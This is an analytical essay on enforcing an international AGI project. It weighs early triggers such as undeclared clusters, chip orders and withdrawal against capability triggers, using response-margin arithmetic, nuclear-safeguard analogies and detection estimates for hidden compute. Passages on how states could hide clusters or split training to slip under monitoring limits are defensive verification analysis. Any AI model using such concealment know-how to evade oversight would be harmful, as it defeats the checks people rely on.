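# Punishing early steps toward AGI defection instead of the finished capability

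## Why punishing a member after it has AGI may come too late

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Some researchers have proposed a joint AGI project, in which member states develop the most advanced AI together and forbid or limit such development anywhere else. A member may still defect, either by leaving openly or by staying and building AGI in secret. The other members have to decide whether penalties begin once the defector has a powerful AI system or earlier, when it takes some visible step towards one.

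### One design for a joint project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a fairly complete design. The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI" and is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's introduction to the wider set of papers, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), describes the plan as work in progress from a line of research that the organisation does not intend to continue. The plan is therefore best read as a worked example, and many of the specifics are probably wrong, as the note itself says.

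The plan has nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included because advanced chip manufacturing depends on them. Other countries, including China, may buy in later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan off the founding list to make Chinese membership more likely. Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52 percent, the other founders share 15 percent, and countries in good standing receive another 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent is for sale to later members, including companies, which get no vote. The United States can therefore settle ordinary questions alone, but major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

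Members promise not to use more than 10^27 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations) in any training run outside the project. A member that wants to exceed this limit needs the project's approval and must accept oversight, so that others can verify that the new model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Non-members are in good standing if they respect the same limit and refrain from aggression against members. In return, they receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody will use AI against their sovereignty. The plan's main penalty is to cut off all AI-related trade with countries that break the limit.

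Forethought relies on physical safeguards in case the United States defects by seizing the data centres after the project has created AGI. Half of the project's computing power sits outside the country, and the leaders of all founding members have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project also encrypts the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and splits them among the founding members, two-thirds of whom must agree to unlock them.

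The voting rules offer little help in that case. Enforcement is a major decision, so it needs two-thirds of the votes, and everyone except the United States holds at most 48 percent combined. On Forethought's numbers, the United States could therefore veto any penalty against itself, though Forethought does not draw this conclusion. The kill switches work only on machines that belong to the project, so a member's own cluster elsewhere would keep running.

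### Why a late penalty may not restrain anyone

Deterrence means keeping someone from an act by threatening a penalty for it. The threat works only if they expect the penalty to be carried out and to hurt. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values sole possession of AGI at 100 and would lose 150 from the penalty. It gains from defecting if it thinks the chance of suffering the penalty is below two in three, because two-thirds of 150 is 100. If the other members double the penalty to 300, the break-even chance falls to one in three. But if the government thinks the chance is one in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 to deter it. That is a hundred times the value it places on sole possession of AGI, and no trade embargo would do that much harm.

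Once a defector has AGI, a penalty could become both less harmful and less likely. An embargo on AI products would hurt the defector less because a country with its own AGI has much less need for other countries' AI. The likelihood of a penalty depends on whether the other members still dare to punish a state whose economic, military and hacking abilities may be growing every month. The defector may eventually gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that the other members can no longer punish it. In the extreme case, according to Forethought, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government after a large enough burst of AI-driven progress.

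A defector with enough chips can reach that point by training a system that can do AI research and setting it to work on the next system. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the loop in three stages: a more capable model supplies more research labour, which raises the total research effort, which yields a more capable model. People call this an intelligence explosion if each round goes faster than the last. Meanwhile, the other members have to notice the defection, gather evidence, debate it and vote. Forethought would let an expert committee decide, if necessary, whether a system counts as AGI. By the time the committee agreed, the defector might be several rounds further on.

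Nobody knows how long the rounds would take. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by a group of forecasters, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) in one year. That timeline is speculative. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the forecasters (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that progress on the measurable items had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

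There is now some direct evidence about the loop as well. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain. This shows that the loop has started, although doubling the speed of one company's research is far from a decisive advantage over other states.

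A government considering defection can reason the same way in advance. If penalties begin only once others have proved that it has AGI, it can expect to be beyond punishment by then, so the threat may not deter it. This argument assumes that a lead in AGI quickly becomes decisive and that the defector believes it will. A government that expects the other members to keep their power over it for another five years has good reason to fear even a slow punishment.

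### The difficulty of proving that a capability exists

Speed is one problem with a capability trigger, a rule under which penalties begin once a state has, or is judged to have, an AI system of a given power. Another is that someone has to establish that the system is that powerful, even if there is enough time to respond.

AI researchers are unsure that this can work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviewers asked about "red lines", which they defined as limits that, if crossed, should trigger a big response by developers or governments. A capability trigger is a red line with a penalty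 attached. Although 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, the group split over whether red lines were a good idea. Almost all favoured rules that make companies disclose more.

Supporters of red lines also saw problems with them, including how to specify them. The more exactly a rule defines the line, for instance as a score on a particular test, the further it drifts from the danger it is supposed to catch. For example, a statement by AI scientists meeting in Beijing would bar any AI system from improving itself without explicit human approval. But one objection in the interviews was that ordinary AI development already involves some self-improvement, down to the optimisation of compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Most participants also expected AI to take over research gradually, first speeding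 up human researchers, then doing parts of their work and finally running whole research cycles alone. A treaty would have to set a limit somewhere in this progression, and a defector could always claim that it hadn't quite reached it.

One former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another said that a line that comes too early blocks useful work, while one that comes too late is useless when people need it.

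Outsiders may not even see the system. Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the strongest research systems for internal use. Their more detailed count is lower. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample was not random, one author developed the categories, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the figures, so the study is better evidence of what the objections are than of how many researchers hold them.

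Capability has meanwhile become harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. In March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The model had nearly exhausted the available tests. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than a year of progress apart.

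METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Software can check code automatically, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of the new tasks, in which models designed tests of AI for METR's staff to score. The staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models have moved in a year from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. This is a problem for a capability trigger, because judgment about research may be exactly the skill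 that separates a useful assistant from a system that can run the research loop by itself.

The general trend in time horizons is more certain than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent whatever the assumptions. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human working time contain a systematic error. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months from METR's update. At that rate, such an error would shift the date on which a model crosses a given threshold by about four months either way. A forecaster can tolerate that, but a trigger for punishment depends on the horizon itself, and four months may be most of the time the other members have to act.

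It is also unclear where to draw the line. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) could not say which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does.

All these measurements come from models whose makers let others test them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, which had agreed to the study. The company still redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government breaking a treaty would show inspectors far less and would contest whatever they found.

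### Moving the penalty to an earlier step

The proposed remedy is a precursor trigger, a rule under which penalties begin at an earlier observable step, whatever the state's AI can yet do. There are three standard examples:

- building an undeclared cluster, a group of AI chips above an agreed size that the owner has not reported to the project's inspectors
- acquiring a large number of advanced chips
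- giving notice of withdrawal from the agreement

Inspectors can count chips without knowing how capable the software on them is, and a withdrawal notice is public. Each of these steps can also come before the defector's AI has accelerated anything. Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP partly takes this approach, since it applies to the size of a training run rather than the resulting model's capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has drafted an agreement on superintelligence based on limits on computing. The time gained from an earlier trigger depends on how long detection and decision take, and on how fast the defector can add computing power in the meantime.

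One drawback of gaining time by acting early is false alarms, where the trigger fires although no defection is under way. A company may have missed a filing deadline for an ordinary commercial data centre. A government may buy chips for its universities, or leave the project over money. The earlier the step, the more innocent explanations it has, and punishing innocent members gives them a reason to leave the project. The warning from the interviews about lines that come too early therefore applies more strongly here than to capability triggers.

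The other part is preemptive escalation, in which an early alarm provokes the confrontation it was meant to prevent. A government that expects punishment at the first step may hide that step or rush through the later ones. Its rivals may see the alarm as their last chance to use force. Forethought mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war among the threats other countries could make if the United States pursued AGI alone. Some strategists expect rival powers to sabotage each other's projects routinely. A precursor trigger would bring such threats forward to a time when there is still little evidence of wrongdoing.

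Both drawbacks are harder to justify if AI progress is slow, because the members could then watch a defector's systems improve, argue about them for a year or two and still punish in time. An early trigger would add false alarms and little benefit. Forecasts differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By contrast, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer than those of the tasks AI completes in real work at the two companies.

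Davidson takes a middle view. He thinks full automation of AI research has come much closer, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent an explosion. Even if it does, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. At three times the old pace, if the members took a year to settle a dispute, the defector would gain what used to be three years of progress.

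## How much time an earlier trigger gains

An early trigger is worth its drawbacks only if it leaves the other members time to act. To work out how much time, start with the breakout time, counted from the step that sets off the trigger to the moment the defector has a decisive advantage. Then subtract three delays: how long the members take to detect the step, how long they take to decide on a penalty, and how long the penalty takes to hurt. The remainder is the response margin:

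*response margin = breakout time − (detection + decision + effect)*

The margin must be positive for the penalty to hurt the defector while it is still vulnerable; if the margin is negative, even a severe penalty comes too late. A margin of zero is hardly better, because an embargo does its damage over months and this one would only begin to take effect on the day the defector could withstand it.

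### The margin at each step of one defection

The following example uses invented numbers. A member orders chips in month 0 for a cluster that it will not declare. Construction starts in month 3 and takes a year, so the cluster powers on in month 15, and training begins a month later. In month 20 the member has a system that can do AI research, and after six more months of accelerating progress the member has a decisive advantage. The other members take three months to agree on an embargo, which takes another five months to hurt the defector. How long they take to detect the defection depends on the step, because a chip order leaves little more than a paper trail, while a large data centre draws a lot of power once it is running.

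| Step that sets off the trigger | Month | Breakout time from that step | Detection | Decision and effect | Response margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip order | 0 | 26 months | 4 | 8 | 14 months |
| Start of construction | 3 | 23 months | 3 | 8 | 12 months |
| Power-on | 15 | 11 months | 1 | 8 | 2 months |
| Start of training | 16 | 10 months | 2 | 8 | 0 months |
| AI that can do AI research | 20 | 6 months | 3 | 8 | −5 months |

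On these assumptions, an embargo tied to the chip order or the start of construction begins to hurt with a year or more to spare, while one tied to the finished capability begins to hurt five months too late. Most of the time gained is the year that construction takes.

Nobody has good estimates for most of these intervals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as open questions how long a state would need to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given capability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites some evidence on construction from the research group Epoch AI. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four. Faster construction reduces the time gained from an early trigger. If the defector in the example also built in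 four months, the margins for the chip order and the start of construction would fall to six and four months, and the other three would stay the same.

The speed of the final stretch affects all five margins equally. If the defector needed one month instead of six to turn its research system into a decisive advantage, every margin would shrink by five months, and only the chip order and the start of construction would leave any time. A slower final stretch would help the capability trigger, at least in theory. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a pause in AI development by two rival countries, uses the *AI 2027* forecasters' figure of 18 months for the step from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the final stretch in the example took that long, even the capability trigger would leave seven months.

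In Gan's model, however, AI at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and about three to cover the second. If the other members became convinced only at the halfway point, they would have about three months left for a response that takes eight.

### How likely punishment has to be

A government thinking of defecting will make its own estimate of whether the others can respond in time. Let *V* be the value to it of a successful defection, *W* the value of staying in the project, and *C* its net loss if the others punish it in time. If *p* is the chance of timely punishment, defection is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC* on average. Staying is at least as good when *W* is no smaller than that, which rearranges to:

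*p* ≥ (*V* − *W*) / (*V* + *C*)

A defector punished in time loses the prize and also incurs the penalty. The formula simplifies by counting a late penalty as zero.

Suppose, again for illustration, that *V* is 100, *W* is 20 and *C* is 60. The chance of timely punishment then has to be at least 80/160, or one half, to deter defection. Under a late trigger, it might be only 0.1. Defection would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84, more than four times the value of staying. Under an early trigger, suppose the others have a 0.7 chance of detecting the step, a 0.9 chance of being willing to punish it if they detect it, and a 0.95 chance of punishing it in time if they are willing. The product is about 0.6, which makes defection worth about 4, so the government stays.

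If the chance of detection were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the product would be 0.43 and defection would be worthwhile again. It would also be worthwhile if the chance that the others are willing to punish dropped below about 0.75. Both chances could easily be lower for an early trigger than for a late one, because governments may hesitate to impose punishment over a building site that might have an innocent purpose. An earlier trigger improves deterrence only if the extra time outweighs any loss in detection and willingness.

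Members can also deter defection by raising the penalty or the value of membership, *W*. If *p* stays at 0.1, they would have to raise the penalty from 60 to 700 to deter the same government. Making membership more valuable is often easier. Raising *W* from 20 to 50 lowers the required chance of punishment from 50 to 31 percent. To get the same effect from the penalty alone, the members would have to raise it from 60 to 156. Profit shares and access to the project's models therefore strengthen the deterrent, while false alarms weaken it by making membership less attractive.

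Gan derives a condition of the same form. In that model, the other country punishes a defector by resuming its own AI development, which starts a race. Gan sets the value of an unanswered breakout at 3.2, of mutual restraint at 2.5 and of a race at 1.0. The required chance of timely detection is then 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. This is lower than the 50 percent above mainly because restraint is worth more than three-quarters as much as a successful breakout, compared with a fifth in the earlier example. Gan says that no evidence guides the values behind these payoffs, so neither percentage is an estimate of what real governments would need. The comparison does show that the required chance of detection depends heavily on how much members value the agreement.

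Even if a 32 percent chance of failure is enough to deter, a government that defects anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. It might do so because it misjudges the odds or has a leader who likes taking risks. On Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. Members who regard a single successful defection as a catastrophe should fund that extra monitoring rather than stop at the level needed for deterrence.

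### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear safeguards already use a trigger that comes before a finished weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Its inspectors look for the diversion of enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA describes its safeguards as a warning system and a deterrent, because they "introduce the risk of early detection".

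How quickly inspectors should notice a diversion depends on how quickly a state could use the material. The IAEA's 2022 glossary estimates that converting plutonium or highly enriched uranium into the metal components of a bomb would take 7 to 10 days if it is already metal, one to three weeks if it is in a pure compound such as an oxide, and one to three months if it is in spent fuel. Low-enriched uranium would take three to 12 months. These figures assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, which is a sensible assumption about a state that is cheating on a treaty. The agency's 2001 glossary set matching goals for detecting a diversion: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The IAEA could accept longer times in states where it had found no sign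 of undeclared nuclear activity.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper from the American nonproliferation institute NPEC, says that detection time should correspond roughly to conversion time. This is a weak standard for the response margin, because if detection takes as long as conversion, no time is left to decide on a penalty or make it hurt. The problem is worse for plutonium metal, since inspectors could meet their one-month goal and still find the material missing about three weeks after the state had made it into bomb parts. The conversion estimates leave out transport and final assembly, which add a little time, but the goals still do more to raise the risk of getting caught than to guarantee that anybody can respond.

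The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked on the other side of the formula by lengthening the breakout time. In April of that year, the White House estimated that Iran needed two to three months to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. The framework, as published by USIP (the United States Institute of Peace), would extend this to at least one year for at least ten years. Iran would reduce its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and use only 5,060 of those for enrichment. It would also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300.

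The number of centrifuges determined how fast Iran could enrich, and the stockpile determined how much of the work it had already done. If all 19,000 machines had been running before, the cut to 5,060 would make the same work take about 3.75 times as long, so a breakout time of two to three months would become roughly seven and a half to eleven. This calculation is rough, but it suggests why the deal also had to shrink the stockpile. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* attributes a breakout time of more than a year to the two limits together.

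JINSA (2022), a think tank critical of the Iran nuclear deal, warned that the United States and its partners could struggle to detect and answer a breakout that took less than two months. If detecting a breakout, deciding on a response and waiting for it to take effect takes three months in total, Iran's original breakout time of two to three months leaves no time to spare and may be up to a month too short. A one-year breakout time leaves nine months to spare.

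Time gained like this can be lost again. The deal let Iran store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. The Washington Institute also pointed to research on newer models, estimated to be ten to twenty times more efficient, although getting them to work at scale would probably take at least three years. Better algorithms could similarly get more out of a fixed stock of AI chips. Iran expanded its programme after the United States left the deal in 2018. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's top policy official, later testified that the breakout time had fallen from about a year to 12 days (International Business Times, *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*).

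### Defecting with clusters that everyone knows about

The timeline above assumed that the defector has to build new clusters. A state that already has large declared clusters can instead divert them from serving customers, or from the project's work, to its own AGI, so ordering and construction triggers would never fire. In the example, such a defection begins when training starts, ten months before the decisive advantage, and the margin is zero. If the state also starts with a model that is already close to doing AI research, it may need little more than six months, which would make the margin negative.

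Inspectors would also have a harder time noticing undeclared use of a declared cluster, because the building and its power supply look the same whatever the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats such use as a separate problem from undeclared clusters. Much of the discussion of cheating concerns hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a well-concealed site might hold up to 100,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), but a leading member's declared clusters could hold many times that.

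One remedy is to monitor what the chips do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips and would check whether the chips were running existing AI systems or training new ones. The trigger would then be a forbidden use of known chips, which comes later than construction and so leaves less time. This trigger helps only if the inspectors notice the forbidden use within days or weeks.

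Gan models this kind of defection, in which the cheat resumes research with the computing power it already has. Two countries pause, one six months behind the other. If the follower cheats, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, twice its lag. In Gan's calibration, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes.

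Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7, even though the capability gap has not changed. Detecting the cheating after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year in. A treaty with a fixed inspection schedule would become steadily less safe even if no one broke it.

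Gan also works out when the agreement stops being worth its cost, since a shorter window requires more monitoring. With the baseline numbers, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring until month 18.9. A two-month delay in responding brings this date forward to month 10.9, as does computing power that doubles every three months instead of six. Halving the cost of monitoring pushes it back to month 31.8. These dates depend on Gan's chosen inputs and are not forecasts. In the model, a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the leader's paused systems. But under Gan's calibration, a leader that did nothing until the planned end of a 36-month pause would still reach the final level of capability first. If a temporary lead is not decisive, the members have more time than they do in the model.

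Deterrence gets harder as the countries become more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two are equally capable, a country that cheats is ahead at once, and no finite amount of monitoring deters it if being ahead is all that counts. This is a problem for a joint AGI project, which shares its technology among the members by design. The Intelsat-style plan to encrypt the model weights and split them between countries would help, because a defector could not simply take the shared model with it.

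### Stockpiling chips during a pause

Accumulated computing power could have a far larger effect than in Gan's two-year example. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, progress in AI software slows sharply, but the world keeps building data centres. In July 2026, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculated how much this would speed up a breakout. Computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

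By 2033, an explosion would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than in 2030, so one that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. By 2040, it would run about 600 times faster and take roughly 15 hours. An embargo that takes eight months to be agreed and cause damage would come too late, and Forethought warns that even a few days' delay in detection could be fatal. Plan A therefore relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres.

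The factor of five is a judgment. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. The same growth in chips would then speed up research tenfold by 2033 and a hundredfold by 2040, and the year would shrink to about five weeks and then to less than four days. The two assumptions give very different estimates, but no ordinary penalty would be fast enough under either.

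A more important doubt is whether the response margin ends when the explosion does. A state that has had superintelligence for one day still has the same army, factories and power stations as the day before, and its rivals could in principle still bomb its data centres. Forethought expects the advantage to become decisive very quickly, and suggests that a defector might copy its model weights and research elsewhere before an attack. But if turning superintelligence into power over other states took months, the members would regain some time to respond. No historical case shows how long this would take.

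Algorithms accumulate as well as chips. In Plan A, companies have to publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A defector could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. As computing power spreads, more companies and countries can defect this way, so the others have more suspects to watch.

Forethought's alternative is for the members to hold less computing power. They would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. This resembles the Iran deal, which lengthened the breakout time by cutting the number of centrifuges, whereas Plan A allows computing power, the equivalent of centrifuges, to grow. It is also easier to reverse, because members who later decided that they could reliably detect and stop a breakout could build more data centres, while governments that had started with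 the build-up would be very reluctant to destroy theirs. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant favoured a similar variant with tight limits on chip supply and guessed that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years.

Forethought leans towards this option but is unsure because of its serious drawbacks. Progress through computing power is probably safer than progress through software, since developers can run large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. Software also leaks more easily, and a secret project could use it. Such a project would be a greater threat in a world with fewer chips. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is a minor threat when members have declared hundreds of millions, but it could be a serious rival if they had agreed to keep very little computing power.

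## Undeclared computing clusters as a trigger

Members of an agreement can punish a state for an undeclared computing cluster even if they cannot tell what the cluster is for. Suppose the agreement requires each member to report every group of AI chips above a set size on its territory, whoever owns it. Inspectors who find an unreported cluster only have to prove that it exists, exceeds the limit and was not reported. They do not have to prove that the state was trying to build AGI, or that the chips have trained anything. Many countries treat cash at the border similarly. Travellers may carry as much as they like, but they commit an offence if they fail to declare a sum above the limit, even if they obtained the money honestly.

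An honest owner loses little by reporting, so silence about a large site is suspicious in itself. If a defector reports its cluster, inspectors will watch what the chips do. Otherwise it has to hide the cluster well or keep it small, which makes it slow.

Punishing a country for failing to declare a facility has a nuclear precedent. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert, and in June 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement for building an undeclared reactor there. The board did not need to decide whether Syria wanted a bomb, but it did need evidence that the building had been a reactor. This took almost four years, partly because Syria had cleared away the ruins. Proving that a site exists is easier than proving intent, but it can still be slow if the owner refuses to help.

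### Where current proposals set the limit

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the lowest limit, at 16 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 study by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, compares two other proposals that set limits in operations per second. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10^17 operations per second and ban anything above 10^19. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. MIRI counts an H100 as about 10^15 operations per second, which would put the licensing limits at roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s and the bans at roughly 10,000 and 100,000.

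Four of the eight proposals in the study specify no limit, and one limits only the size of training runs. Forethought's Intelsat-style plan also relies on a training limit of 10^27 FLOP. Nobody can see a training run from outside the building, so such a plan would also need a limit on cluster size before an undeclared cluster could trigger a response.

How low the limit should be depends on what a cluster just below it could do. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI's draft would forbid, and one of 10^27 FLOP. The times are simple calculations that assume the chips run at half their peak speed.

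| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 months | 640 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | 6 hours | 8 months |

If runs of 10^24 FLOP are already dangerous, a limit of 16 chips makes sense, because 100 unreported chips could complete such a run within a year. If the danger starts at 10^27, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would be too slow to be much of a threat, and inspectors could concentrate on far larger sites. But the table covers only training from scratch. A state that starts with a strong model, its own or a stolen one, could use a modest cluster to refine it or run many copies as researchers.

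A size limit also needs a definition of a cluster. In MIRI's draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. The last condition covers distributed training, in which many small groups of chips train one model over ordinary internet connections. Such training was already forbidden, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the ban would have been hard to enforce, because each group could stay below the reporting limit and look innocent if inspectors found it.

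MIRI therefore added a second limit, on memory, set at 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. By its estimate, this nearly doubles the cost of secret distributed training and forces a cheat to use five times as many sites. Technicians, who might talk, would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends similar memory limits, together with chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers.

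### What is visible at each size

The limits in these proposals range from 16 to 100,000 chips, and the smaller a cluster is, the fainter its outward signs. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this pattern for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is very hard to miss. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put its power draw at about 130 MW and cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW. Such a site also needs a large workforce and much specialised equipment besides the chips, which means many workers and invoices could reveal it.

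Cooling equipment is the best clue to an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips. A site of this size gives off about 10 MW of heat, usually through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building itself may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite picture. Electricity records help less because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines.

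A cluster of 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. It draws about 1 MW, and somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw at least that much. A cluster of 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and its power use is typical of millions of American businesses, so a satellite analyst would have no reason to single it out. Few people work at such a site, so informants and company records are also less likely to reveal it.

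Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is mostly reliable down to about 10 MW and much worse below that. This boundary relies heavily on one small test. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres found every site in his sample above 10 MW but missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample evidently had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show where in that gap detection starts to fail. Engineering evidence suggests a similar range, since cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

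Searching a whole country for a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large AI data centres, which together hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with spies and legal powers should do considerably better. Still, outsiders cannot yet locate much of the world's computing power, although most of those chips have a known owner.

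### Sites that a state hides on purpose

All these results get worse if the owner is trying to avoid discovery. The study rates satellites, aircraft and power monitoring as only partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective against one of 10,000. The subject has had little research. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), for example, is the first serious investigation of whether a state could train large models in undersea data centres and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them.

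Camouflage hides a computing cluster better from cameras than from the people who order, install and maintain its equipment, any of whom may talk. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors among the sources of human intelligence, and consider such intelligence feasible within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds data centre suppliers' records, as well as social media posts and news reports about unexplained construction. It recommends combining these leads with satellite images, including infrared, and inspections of suspect sites.

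Using several detection methods matters because each can be weak by itself. Suppose that in a given year satellites have a 30 percent chance of exposing a hidden cluster, supplier records 20 percent and informants 30 percent. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 61 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, because a state careful enough to defeat one method is likely to have thought about the others.

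Slow progress also gives others more time to discover a secret project. A project that needs ten years has only an 11 percent chance of staying secret if the yearly chance of discovery is 20 percent, and a 60 percent chance if it is 5 percent. The trigger could therefore deter a defector who could hide a small cluster quite well, as long as the cluster is too small to produce anything dangerous for many years.

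### How much computing power a state could hide

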